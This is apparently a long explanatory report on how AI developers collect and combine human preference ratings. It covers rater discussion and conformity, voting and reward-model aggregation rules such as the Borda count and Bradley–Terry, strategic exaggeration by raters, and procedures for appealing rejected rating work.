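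Raters can also challenge instructions more usefully if they know what the ratings are for. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey in which over two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers believed that knowing a task's purpose would help them.

### What discussion does to accuracy

In another version of the *Cicero* experiment, Chen and colleagues paired raters who disagreed and had them argue in a live chat. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when raters read a written reason instead. The researchers read the chats and judged that 79 percent of the changed answers came from a convincing argument and 18 percent from a better understanding of the rules. On a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, 12 raters' accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent after discussion, but this test had no comparison group.

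Each discussion about the sentences took around 225 seconds of rater time. Suppose a company has 100,000 pairs of answers and raters clearly disagree about 24 percent of them, as in one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. Discussing every dispute would take at least 1,500 hours. A large AI company could pay for that many hours, but Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data, collecting more ratings may be better value. Their advice concerns accuracy, though, and extra ratings would not show whether a dissenter had misread an item or noticed something the others missed.

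Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether discussion itself caused the gains. They put 316 Mechanical Turk workers in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups discussed similar sentences about where people had lived or died, and others discussed whether a product review was sarcastic. After two rounds of discussion, each member privately chose a final answer or marked the item "irresolvable".

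On sentences with a known answer, accuracy rose among people who discussed their answers. It did not rise detectably among 24 people who only reconsidered their answers, or among 26 who saw others' answers but could not discuss them. These comparison groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Like *Cicero*, the study measured accuracy on questions with right answers, not whether raters thought the procedure was fair.

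More recent work suggests that raters can benefit from arguments without talking to one another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. In experiments with 507 people, they tested individual judges, groups that discussed the arguments and groups that voted. Of the group methods, a weighted vote was the most accurate for people, raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. A company could show raters the best reasons on each side and then have them answer independently.

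### What discussion does to agreement

Chen and Zhang used discussion to write guidelines for other raters. They first collected ratings of how similar 50 pairs of words were and how toxic 50 online comments were. Forty people then discussed items like these in groups of two or three and proposed guidelines, for instance that a statement about policies rather than people is not toxic. New raters applied these guidelines, while others received extra context instead, such as the comment someone was replying to.

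In the tenth of items on which raters had disagreed most, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 percent for word pairs and 11 percent for comments. In the most ambiguous tenth, context reduced ambiguity by 21 percent for word pairs and 26 percent for comments. Each tenth contained only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. But context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones, so chance alone probably does not explain the reductions.

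The guidelines had no significant effect over the full set of items, so a company should probably reserve discussion for its most disputed items and supply any missing context first. The study measured uncertainty, not accuracy or fairness, and cannot show that the new rules were good. A few people decided that criticism of policies is not toxic, and other raters then applied their rule.

The Jigsaw researchers reported a larger gain. Their raters had three training sessions and then met weekly during ten weeks of work. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was on average 0.248 higher than in an earlier dataset rated by an online crowd. For ratings of curiosity, it was 0.625 compared with 0.193. But the researchers did not assign raters to the two methods at random. They also selected their raters by interview and employed them for 17 hours a week, so discussion may account for only part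 of the difference.

Agreement can also rise simply because raters have seen the expected answer. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, trainee raters' agreement with reference answers rose from 65.4 to 92.3 percent after they saw those answers. The researchers warn against treating the higher figure as a measure of independent reliability. Even when raters do discuss their ratings, errors can remain. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), deliberation between AI graders raised perfect agreement from 29 to 74 percent for one class of students, but each grader still tended to mark high or low as it had before.

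Raters often seem to like discussion. In exit interviews and surveys, Jigsaw's raters described the meetings as helpful, and one was glad to learn that colleagues were "all, more or less, on the same page". Most of the students who classified images of skin lesions for *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) said that discussing disagreements helped them understand why people label the same image differently. These comments are about how useful discussion was, and a rater could find it useful and still think that the company treats dissenters unfairly.

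### How discussion can silence dissent

Suppose a company wants to know what the public thinks of the cutting joke. It draws discussion groups at random from a large population in which 60 percent prefer the cutting joke and 40 percent the gentle one. If everyone adopts their group's initial majority view, support for the cutting joke rises to 65 percent with groups of three, 68 percent with groups of five and 85 percent with groups of 25. With groups of 25, the company would conclude that only 15 percent of the public prefer the gentle joke, when 40 percent do.

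Conformity can also make groups worse at establishing facts, because a majority is more reliable than one rater only when its members judge independently. If two of three raters follow the third, the group is no more accurate than that one person. Discussion has to improve the raters' judgment enough to make up for this loss.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups split two to one ended with the majority's answer about half the time, and concluded that their method discouraged conformity. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so majorities may still have persuaded dissenters more often than the reverse.

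More worryingly, Carro and colleagues report that in panels of similar judges, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it more often than those with a wrong answer adopted the right one, even when the correct judges were more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The study used both people and AI models as judges, so it is only a tentative warning about human raters.

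One member can also dominate a discussion. In Schaekermann's study, groups in which some members wrote much more than others were more likely to agree, and their agreed answers were more likely to be right. On a factual item, this may be because someone who knows the rule has more to say. There is no similar reason to trust the most talkative person's judgment of whether a joke is funny. A confident or senior rater may also prevail just because the others give up.

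Schaekermann and colleagues used text chat and pseudonyms, which hide names and tone of voice. Chat may discourage disagreement in other ways, though. *Context and Medium Matter* randomly assigned people to discuss politics in a live chat or face to face. People in the chat disagreed less often and less boldly, and they did not sustain their disagreement.

Pay can add to the pressure to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct answer, which gave dissenters a reason to concede. The Jigsaw project raised one group's pay from $15 to $18 an hour after the group worked quickly and had good agreement scores.

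### Protecting dissent during a discussion

The most important safeguard is to have raters record an answer before the discussion and to keep it alongside their later one. Which answer the company should use depends on the raters' role. The later answers are usually better evidence about facts, and the earlier ones about public opinion, since the wider public has not taken part in the discussion. If raters have authority to decide, their later votes should count, as legislators vote after a debate.

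Raters should also give their final answers privately and be free to leave an item unresolved, as they were in Schaekermann's study. If the remaining disagreement is about values, the company should record the split instead of having a manager break the tie.

Raters should not have to do extra unpaid work because they disagree. In Schaekermann's study, raters who disagreed often would have had more items to discuss, so the researchers gave other raters extra items to even out the workload. Otherwise, raters could have saved time by guessing what most people would say. Raters who completed every stage earned about $6 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Chen and Zhang paid $20 for an hour-long discussion task. Pay should cover the time raters spend waiting for a partner to reply, and it should not depend on whether they agree.

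Projects that cannot afford regular discussion could hold a single meeting. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), researchers paid five political science students €25 an hour to divide citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. After a third of the work, four of the students met to discuss items they had handled very differently. The average score on a measure of disagreement then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, although practice may explain some of that small improvement.

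### Telling raters what became of their objections

Raters can persuade one another without learning whether anyone with power over the training data has read their arguments. People who keep speaking up and see no change can become more dissatisfied than if nobody had asked them, so a company should invite only as many comments as it can answer.

None of the discussion experiments tested how raters respond to such an answer, so its contents have to follow from research in courts and workplaces. A good reply would state how many raters objected and why, what the company changed, what it refused to change and for what reason, and what will happen to the dissenting ratings. In the joke example, it might read:

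> In March, 100 people ranked three answers to a request for a joke about a religious community. Forty ranked the cutting joke last, and 31 of them explained why. Twelve said the instructions did not make clear whether to judge how funny or how acceptable an answer was. The project team agreed and has rewritten the instructions. Nineteen said a model should never mock this community. The team has not adopted that rule, because the project asked for people's own preferences and 60 raters preferred the joke. All 40 dissenting rankings will stay in the training data. Disagreeing has not affected anyone's pay or access to work. Anyone who thinks the team has misunderstood an objection can write to it until 30 April.

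The company should send this reply to all 100 raters, because raters in the majority may dissent on the next item. The reply also has to be true, so the company must decide how it will use a split in the ratings before it promises to preserve one. The reply will probably not satisfy the 19 raters whose objection is moral, but it gives them honest information to help them decide whether to keep rating jokes like this one.

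## Combining ratings that conflict

Discussion can clear up misreadings, but the 40 raters who dislike the cutting joke may still dislike it afterwards. The company then has to turn all 100 raters' ratings into something a model can learn from. Given the same ratings, some common methods favour the cutting joke (X) and others favour the gentle one (Y).

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules, such as voting systems, that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers should use it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argued this because disagreement will not go away, so developers should look for a principled way to combine preferences rather than for a single true preference.

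### Counting votes and averaging scores

Under majority vote, the company trains the model to prefer answer A to answer B if more than half of the raters do. X beats both Y and the polite refusal (Z) by 60 to 40, so the training data leave out the preferences of the 40. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the discarded ratings are not a random selection, so the remaining ratings are a worse estimate of average opinion. They also cite a study in which combined ratings agreed disproportionately often with white raters.

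Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel. Each rater scores each answer, and the company uses the mean:

average score of A = sum of all raters' scores for A / number of raters

Suppose the raters of the joke score each answer from 0 to 10 as follows.

| Answer | Score from each of the 60 | Score from each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, the cutting joke | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Y, the gentle joke | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
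| Z, the refusal | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

Y wins because the 60 give up very little by accepting it, while the 40 gain a lot. But averaging rewards people who exaggerate. If 25 of the 60 gave X a 10 and Y a 0, X would win. An average can also hide a split, since X would get the same 5.2 if everyone were lukewarm about it.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the judgments of doctors who sometimes make mistakes. It assumes that each item has a true answer and that each rater has their own pattern of errors. For any possible answer k,

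chance that k is true ∝ (how common k is) × (for each rater, the chance of giving the rating they gave if k were true, all multiplied together)

Nobody knows the error patterns at the start. The method therefore usually begins with the majority's answers, estimates how often each rater departs from them, recalculates the answers with those estimates, and repeats the process until the results settle. In the simplest case, with two equally common answers and raters who are equally accurate on both, this amounts to a weighted vote:

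weight of a rater = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A rater with 90 percent accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60 percent accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so one rater at 90 percent outvotes five at 60 percent. For medical facts, this is clearly better than giving every rater an equal vote.

For contested jokes, the method can treat a minority's taste as incompetence. Suppose half the items are ordinary and half are contested. As in the screening example, both groups match the accepted answers on 90 percent of ordinary items, but on contested items the larger group matches 80 percent of the time and the smaller group 20 percent. If the method accepts the majority's answers as true, it will estimate accuracies of about 85 percent for the larger group and 55 percent for the smaller. Each member of the larger group then counts almost nine times as much as a member of the smaller one, and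 the smaller group's share of the total weight falls from 40 percent to about 7 percent. A manager might not notice this drop, because no rater has failed a test or left the project.

### What a pooled reward model learns

A company can also skip the vote and give the reward model every comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this, too, amounts to a voting rule. If the company samples pairs evenly, has unlimited data and lets each answer take any score, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their average win rate:

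average win rate of A = the share of raters who prefer A to B, averaged over every other answer B

Scoring each response by its average win rate against the others is equivalent to the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer X to Y, 60 percent prefer X to Z, and all prefer Y to Z, then X has an average win rate of 0.6. Y wins 40 percent of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, for an average of 0.7. Z averages 0.2. Y therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer X to Y.

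Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the answer with the highest actual win rate must also have the highest score once training stops improving the fit. At that point, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and an answer's predicted win rate always rises with its score.

In the example, the best-fitting scores put Y about 0.31 above X and X about 1.24 above Z. Their predictions for individual pairs are quite wrong, but the average prediction for each answer is right.

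| Comparison | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X is better than Y | 60 percent | 42 percent |
| X is better than Z | 60 percent | 78 percent |
| Y is better than Z | 100 percent | 82 percent |

Trained only on comparisons of X and Y, the reward model scored X 0.41 higher than Y. Hardly anyone wants the refusal, but adding it put Y ahead because the 40 rank it above X. If they had ranked it last, X would have won with an average win rate of 0.8. The training data doesn't show how much the 40 dislike the cutting joke, only how many other answers they prefer to it.

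Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers backed by a narrower majority. That helps the 40 here. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on which answers the company compares. If it draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool, Y scores higher than X only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool. Suppose the company adds three paraphrases of the cutting joke, and raters are evenly split between the versions. The refusal is now one of six answers, and X scores 0.54 to Y's 0.52. Language models routinely produce near copies like these. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define how similar answers must be to count as close.

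Many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. If answer X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, X comes first. A company that treats the majority vote as routine data cleaning can therefore change which answer wins without realising it has made a choice.

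### How the screening rule changed the winner

The earlier screening test, with its 75 percent pass mark, left about 76 raters, roughly 78 percent from one group and 22 percent from the other. With these raters, X's average win rate rises to 0.78, while Y's falls to (0.22 + 1) / 2, or 0.61. The pooled reward model now gives the cutting joke the highest score.

In general, Y wins only while the smaller group makes up more than a third of the pool. With a pass mark of 70 percent, the group would keep about 34 percent of the places and Y would narrowly win. Raising the mark to 75 percent therefore changes what the model learns to say about a religious community, although no rater has changed their opinion. The aggregation rule is also the same, so someone who examined only that step would find nothing wrong.

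If the company knows which group each rater belongs to, it can correct for this by counting each remaining member of the smaller group about 2.4 times. That restores the 60–40 balance, and Y wins again. The correction assumes that raters who passed the test think like those who failed it, which may be false when the test measured taste.

### Anonymity, neutrality and permanent minorities

Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats all raters alike, so that two raters could swap ballots without changing the result. A rule is neutral if it treats all answers alike, so that swapping the names of the answers only swaps their places in the result. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous and neutral, always gives a result (possibly a tie), and lets one changed vote break a tie.

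May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule between two answers, but it doesn't determine which joke should win in the example, which has three. The Copeland and Borda rules are both anonymous and neutral, yet they choose different jokes.

Tyler instead uses neutrality to mean that the decision maker behaves even-handedly. A company that counts votes equally but sets its pass mark to get the joke it prefers satisfies May's condition but violates Tyler's. A company that gives the mocked community's ratings double weight breaks anonymity, but it might still be neutral in Tyler's sense if it announced the rule in advance, gave a relevant reason (such as who bears the harm), and did the same for every community in a similar position. Other raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is favouritism.

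An anonymous and neutral rule can still let the same people lose every time. Suppose the company holds ten votes on jokes about religion. If the same 40 raters dissent each time, they lose all ten, whereas a given rater would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten if the 40 dissenters were drawn at random for each vote. Coyne observes that majority rule is easier to justify to the losing side when they have a chance to win votes on other issues. A company that wants to rely on this argument should check whether its minorities ever do win, which requires recording who cast each vote.

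One way to give a permanent minority some influence is to pick a rater at random for each decision and follow that person's preference. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. The cutting joke would be chosen 60 percent of the time, the gentle one 40 percent, and the refusal never. The drawback is that a rater with an appalling view would sometimes determine the outcome.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

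A company can delay the choice between the 60 and the 40 by training a model to predict the split itself. If q is the predicted share of raters who prefer X to Y, training minimises

error = −(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q))

which is lowest when q is 0.6. This suits ratings that a company collects as evidence of public opinion.

It helps less when a chatbot has to write one joke. Fleisig and colleagues note that researchers lack good ways to judge a single output except by comparing it with the majority's answer. The last stage of training can also erase a split that the reward model preserved. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, training multiplies the odds of Y over X by e^(g/p), where g is the gap in their scores and p is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the gap of 0.31, a model that was equally likely to write either joke would write Y about 1.4 times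 as often as X if the penalty were 1, and about 21 times as often if it were 0.1.

Aida Davani and colleagues proposed modelling each rater in 2022. Their network has shared layers that process the text and a separate output for each rater. Training adds up the errors for each rater over the items that person rated:

total error = sum over raters, and over the items each one rated, of the error in predicting that rater's answer

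The developer can then take a majority of the raters' predicted answers, or treat a wide spread among them as a sign that an item is contested. The model predicts an answer to every item even for raters who saw few, which helps small groups whose members happened not to see a relevant item. But the predictions may be poor for raters who gave few ratings, and the model makes none for people outside the pool.

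Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores, which should be wide where raters differ for reasons the data doesn't record. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their model, differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the researchers combined the two. A company could treat a drop like this as a sign that its raters are applying different standards.

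*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) builds on predictions of individual raters' ratings. A developer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats with raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It then reports the median of those averages.

Suppose the company allows any joke with a jury score of at least 5 and correctly predicts the ratings in the table of scores. A jury with seven members from the larger group and five from the smaller gives joke X an average of 5.1, so the model may tell it. Moving one seat to the smaller group lowers the average to 4.5, so the model may not. If the company publishes the allocation of seats, outsiders can challenge it. Under majority vote, the make-up of the rating pool determines whether the joke is allowed,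 but no one has to defend that make-up.

### Giving groups a guaranteed weight

A simpler approach is to average within each group and then combine the groups:

score of A = (weight of group 1 × group 1's average for A) + (weight of group 2 × group 2's average for A)

With equal weights, Y scores 7.5 and X scores 4.5. Coyne thinks weighting by group may be appropriate when raters provide evidence or exercise authority, but probably isn't when they only extend the designers' judgment.

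Methods that protect the worst-off group choose the answer whose lowest group average is highest. Y's lowest average is 7, Z's is 2 and X's is 1, so Y wins. The rule protects a small group as much as a large one, however extreme its views. If one more rater, counted as a separate group, scored both jokes 0 and the refusal 10, the refusal would win, even though the other 100 raters all prefer the gentle joke.

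A less drastic option is to maximise the average while limiting the harm to any group. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to derive such rules mathematically. They also show that protecting the worst-off is a special case. Their results assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers. The company would still have to decide how much harm to allow.

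The choice of rule also determines how much the screening test matters.

| Rule | Winner with all 100 raters | Winner with the 76 who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | X | X |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | Y | X |
| Average score | Y | Y |
| Equal weight for each group | Y | Y |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Y | Y |

Group-based rules withstand the screening because they don't depend on how many members of each group remain, provided that some do.

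The hardest part of giving groups a guaranteed weight is choosing the groups. A company might divide raters by religion, age, politics or country, and a rater in the minority on one division may be in the majority on another. Each choice protects some people and leaves others outvoted within their own group. For example, if the company gave a religious community a guaranteed weight, a dissenting member who enjoys harsh jokes about the community would lose influence.

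Group labels are also often poor guides to what people think. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict disagreement about hate speech well. In another study, raters' use of social media and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem improved predictions a great deal. A company that assumes all members of a group agree is stereotyping them. It may also burden people from small groups by repeatedly asking them to rate upsetting material, and collecting details about them puts their privacy at risk.

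Some methods group raters by how they answer instead of by demographic labels, and train a separate reward model for each group. Halpern and others fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split, without first sorting raters into groups. For the joke, a model that prefers X might carry 60 percent of the weight and one that prefers Y 40 percent. The chatbot could then offer both jokes, or use whichever model best matches the user. Matching the user works for tone and length, but here it would give the cutting joke to people who enjoy it, and the community the joke is about would have no say.

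### Guarantees that common methods fail

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires A to rank above B if every rater prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method for combining ratings to choose a ranking that agrees with the majority of raters on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

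The joke example violates the majority requirement because majorities support the order X, Y, Z on every pair, but a pooled reward model ranks Y first. Whether this is a fault depends on how much weight one gives to majorities, since it lets Y, the compromise, win. Violating Pareto optimality is much harder to defend because it overrules a preference that every rater shares.

Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can violate both requirements, even with every rater's complete ranking. Their counterexample contains three answers and a near copy of each. All raters prefer the same one of these copies to its original, but they disagree about how to rank the three originals, which differ from each other much more. The weights that best fit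 the raters' rankings of the originals score that copy below its original.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare training a reward model to spending a limited budget. Training gains most from getting common comparisons and large differences right, so it may sacrifice a preference that all raters share between two similar answers. They proved that such errors, called Pareto failures, can persist in more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks.

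Training only on majority verdicts satisfies the majority requirement, but Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule based solely on those verdicts can violate Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that meets both requirements. It excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, then fills each place in turn with whichever feasible answer has won the most head-to-head contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm that produced fewer violations of both requirements than a linear Bradley–Terry model in tests that included real preference data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that choosing the comparisons differently can also restore Pareto optimality, but only for linear models under idealised conditions, and the majority requirement can still fail.

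These proofs show that failures can happen, but not that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously. They consider the problem more pressing when developers train on a few written principles and treat each principle as a voter. A reward model could then score an answer higher than the alternative even though it is less helpful, more toxic, and worse under every principle in the list.

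Separate research examines how much benefit people lose when a company knows only which answers they prefer, not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own preferences, so people choose more consistently when they care more.

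The loss arises because a strong preference and a mild one can produce nearly the same vote. Suppose 9 percent of users badly need certain information and the other 91 percent would slightly rather see something else. If the first group almost always chooses it and the second chooses almost at random, with a slight lean against it, the comparisons can come out at 50–50. In one such case, the information is worth about two and a half times as much to the average user as the alternatives, but the totals don't show this. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college admissions chatbot learns not to mention grants for low-income students because most of its users are wealthy.

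Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss if each person supplies only one comparison. If people choose the better of two answers about 99 percent of the time when the two differ in quality as much as possible, every method can do about 2.5 times worse than the best achievable result in the worst case. The worst case for a pooled reward model is higher, but no more than about 6.4 times. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the worst case far higher, and there may be no limit if the company samples the two answers in a pair together instead of independently.

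The method with the best guarantee is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. No method can guarantee a better worst case across all possible populations, but this doesn't ensure a good result for a particular one. If one answer beats every other head to head, Nash learning without the penalty always chooses it. In the example, it chooses the cutting joke, even though the gentle joke has a much higher average score.

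Better data can help more than a better formula for combining ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under fairly mild conditions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal how preferences are distributed. This requires the company to record which ratings came from the same person, because pooling ratings anonymously loses that information.

### When raters exaggerate

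All these rules assume that raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people a reason not to. If 21 of the 60 who like the cutting joke falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the gentle joke, the gentle joke's average win rate falls below 0.6 and the cutting joke wins. Raters can also manipulate the rule that protects the worst-off group. The 60 could score both alternatives 0, and the cutting joke would then win with a lowest group average of 1.

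In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proved that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. The rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. They also proved that, in the worst case, a method that never rewards dishonesty can deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit with k raters, or 1 percent with 100 raters.

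Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two methods that, in their setting, give nobody a reason to lie: random dictatorship and a separate vote on each choice the model will face. Both work because they ignore how strongly people say they feel. This doesn't conflict with the result about poor performance, since a method can remove the reason to lie and still produce poor choices.

Paid raters who see a few pairs and never learn how the company uses their ratings have little reason to plan such tactics. The danger is greater when a company invites campaigners or members of an affected community to rate answers on a subject they care about, and these are also the cases where it most needs their views.

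Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates a set of weights for each rater and takes the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. Under their assumptions, raters gain little by exaggerating, and performance approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. Making an already extreme score more extreme does not change the median, which limits the effect of exaggeration but also of sincere strong feelings. Taking the median of the jokes' scores directly gives X an 8 and Y a 7, so the cutting joke wins, and it would still win if each of the 40 had scored it 0.

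## Explaining decisions to raters and hearing their appeals

A company can combine only the ratings it has kept, whichever rule it uses to combine them. It may have rejected some as careless, lowered the scores of the raters who gave them, or removed those raters from the project. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and often only the rater has both the knowledge and the motive to say so. Hearing appeals therefore protects the training data as well as the rater.

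### What raters learn when a company rejects their work

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 US workers on Mechanical Turk about the site's participation agreement. Of these, 437 concerned rejected work. Under the agreement, a customer could refuse to pay for a completed task and still keep the results, and Amazon took no part in disputes.

The workers accepted that customers should be able to reject work by people who hadn't read the instructions, but they objected to losing pay over a customer's mistakes. One worker lost payment for skipping the translation part of a survey that had no translation part. Another said a customer admitted inexperience in a reply but let the rejection stand and kept the data. Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rate, which determined who could take better-paid tasks.

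More recent evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, many of whom rate AI outputs or search results, and interviews with 15 of them. Only 14 percent said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Thirty-one percent said a company had suspended them, and 88 percent of those workers received no pay during the suspension.

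One worker for the platform Outlier asked about a suspension and got what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager the worker happened to know reversed the decision. Another worker, an expert in business, said that a non-expert had marked down their work and that managers often avoided appeals by telling people to do more tasks to raise their average.

Neither source can show how often companies reject good work. The Mechanical Turk comments concern an agreement from 2012, and the union recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with grievances are probably easier to find. The two sources are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes companies make and of how little some workers learn about them.

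### Four decisions a rater may want to contest

A rater may want to contest a gold answer, a rejected task, a quality score or removal from a project. The table gives a suggested procedure for each, with illustrative time limits.

| Decision | What the rater receives | Who reviews it | Days to appeal, then to decide | Remedy for the rater | Repair to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | The expected answer and the guideline behind it | Someone who knows the subject and didn't write the answer | 14, then 7 | A new score without the faulty question | Rescore everyone who saw the question and restore ratings lost because of it |
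| Rejected task | The item and the specific fault | A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict | 14, then 3 | Payment and a corrected approval rate | Put the rating back |
| Quality score | The score, its formula and the items that lowered it | Someone outside the project team | 14, then 7 | A corrected score and access to any work it blocked | Recalculate any weight that depended on the score |
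| Removal | The grounds and the evidence, before the removal takes effect | Someone outside both the project and the contractor running it | 14, then 10 | Reinstatement and pay for lost work | Restore any ratings discarded with the rater |

Whoever reviews a rater's appeal needs the power to reverse the decision and should have no financial reason to uphold it. The rater's role determines what counts as a mistake. If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment to new cases, they can argue that a gold answer contradicts the company's guidelines, but not that the company has bad taste. Raters who are there to provide evidence of public opinion can object to any gold answer to a question of taste.

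Showing raters the gold answer to a question spoils the question for future use. A company can reasonably wait to reveal the answer until it retires the question, unless a rater has already lost pay or work because of that question.

The last column of the table matters because one faulty decision can affect many people. In the joke example, the screening test removed more than half of the group of 40, mostly because of ten contested gold questions. Suppose one of the removed raters appeals and shows that those questions had no right answer. If the company reinstates only that person, the group's share of the pool rises from about 22 to 23 percent, and a pooled reward model still gives the cutting joke the highest score. If it rescores everyone on the 30 ordinary questions, nearly all of the 40 are back in the pool and the gentle joke gets the highest score.

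A company can make this kind of repair only if it keeps the ratings it rejects and records which ratings went into each version of the model. Restoring a rating doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Hearing appeals before training starts is much cheaper, and a company that can't do so should at least correct the data for the next version.

McInnis and colleagues suggest letting people redo rejected work. This suits a misclick or a missed instruction, but it would be a poor remedy when a rater sincerely disagrees, because raters who can get paid by changing their answer will learn to give the expected one.

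They also propose a button for reporting broken tasks. When a bug got into one of their own tasks, 36 workers emailed them within minutes. A company that groups such complaints can deal with all of them at once. Complaints are also useful when the rater is wrong. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, points out that appeals show how well people understand a platform's policies. If 30 raters make the same mistaken appeal, the instructions probably need rewriting.

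### How much review a decision deserves

A company cannot hold a hearing over every $3 task. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, invited him to submit more evidence, and then ended his benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

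Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, said that courts should consider three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, who wanted a hearing before his disability benefits were cut off. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decision to end them rested largely on medical reports, which a reviewer can assess on paper. He could also have a full hearing later and would receive back payments if he won. The ruling concerns what governments owe people, so it doesn't bind an AI company, though some raters have separate statutory rights to a review. Its reasoning can still help a company decide how much review to offer.

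The Court did not reduce its test to a formula, but a simple version of the first two factors is

value of a review = chance the decision is wrong × chance the review corrects it × cost of the mistake

Suppose 10 percent of a company's decisions are wrong and review catches three quarters of these errors. Reviewing a rejected $3 task is then worth 0.10 × 0.75 × $3, or about $0.23, while reviewing a removal that costs the rater $800 in lost work is worth $60. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, 23 cents pays for about 27 seconds of the reviewer's time and $60 pays for two hours. On these figures, the company should review removals carefully but can't afford to read a long appeal about each rejected task.

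A review is worth more if a rejection has further consequences. Suppose one rejection in 50 pushes a rater's approval rate below a threshold and costs that person $800 in future work. A mistaken rejection then costs an average of $3 plus $16, and a review is worth about $1.43. The $800 may be too low. In the union survey, the median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, so $800 is less than two weeks' pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for specialists, who would earn $800 in under six hours.

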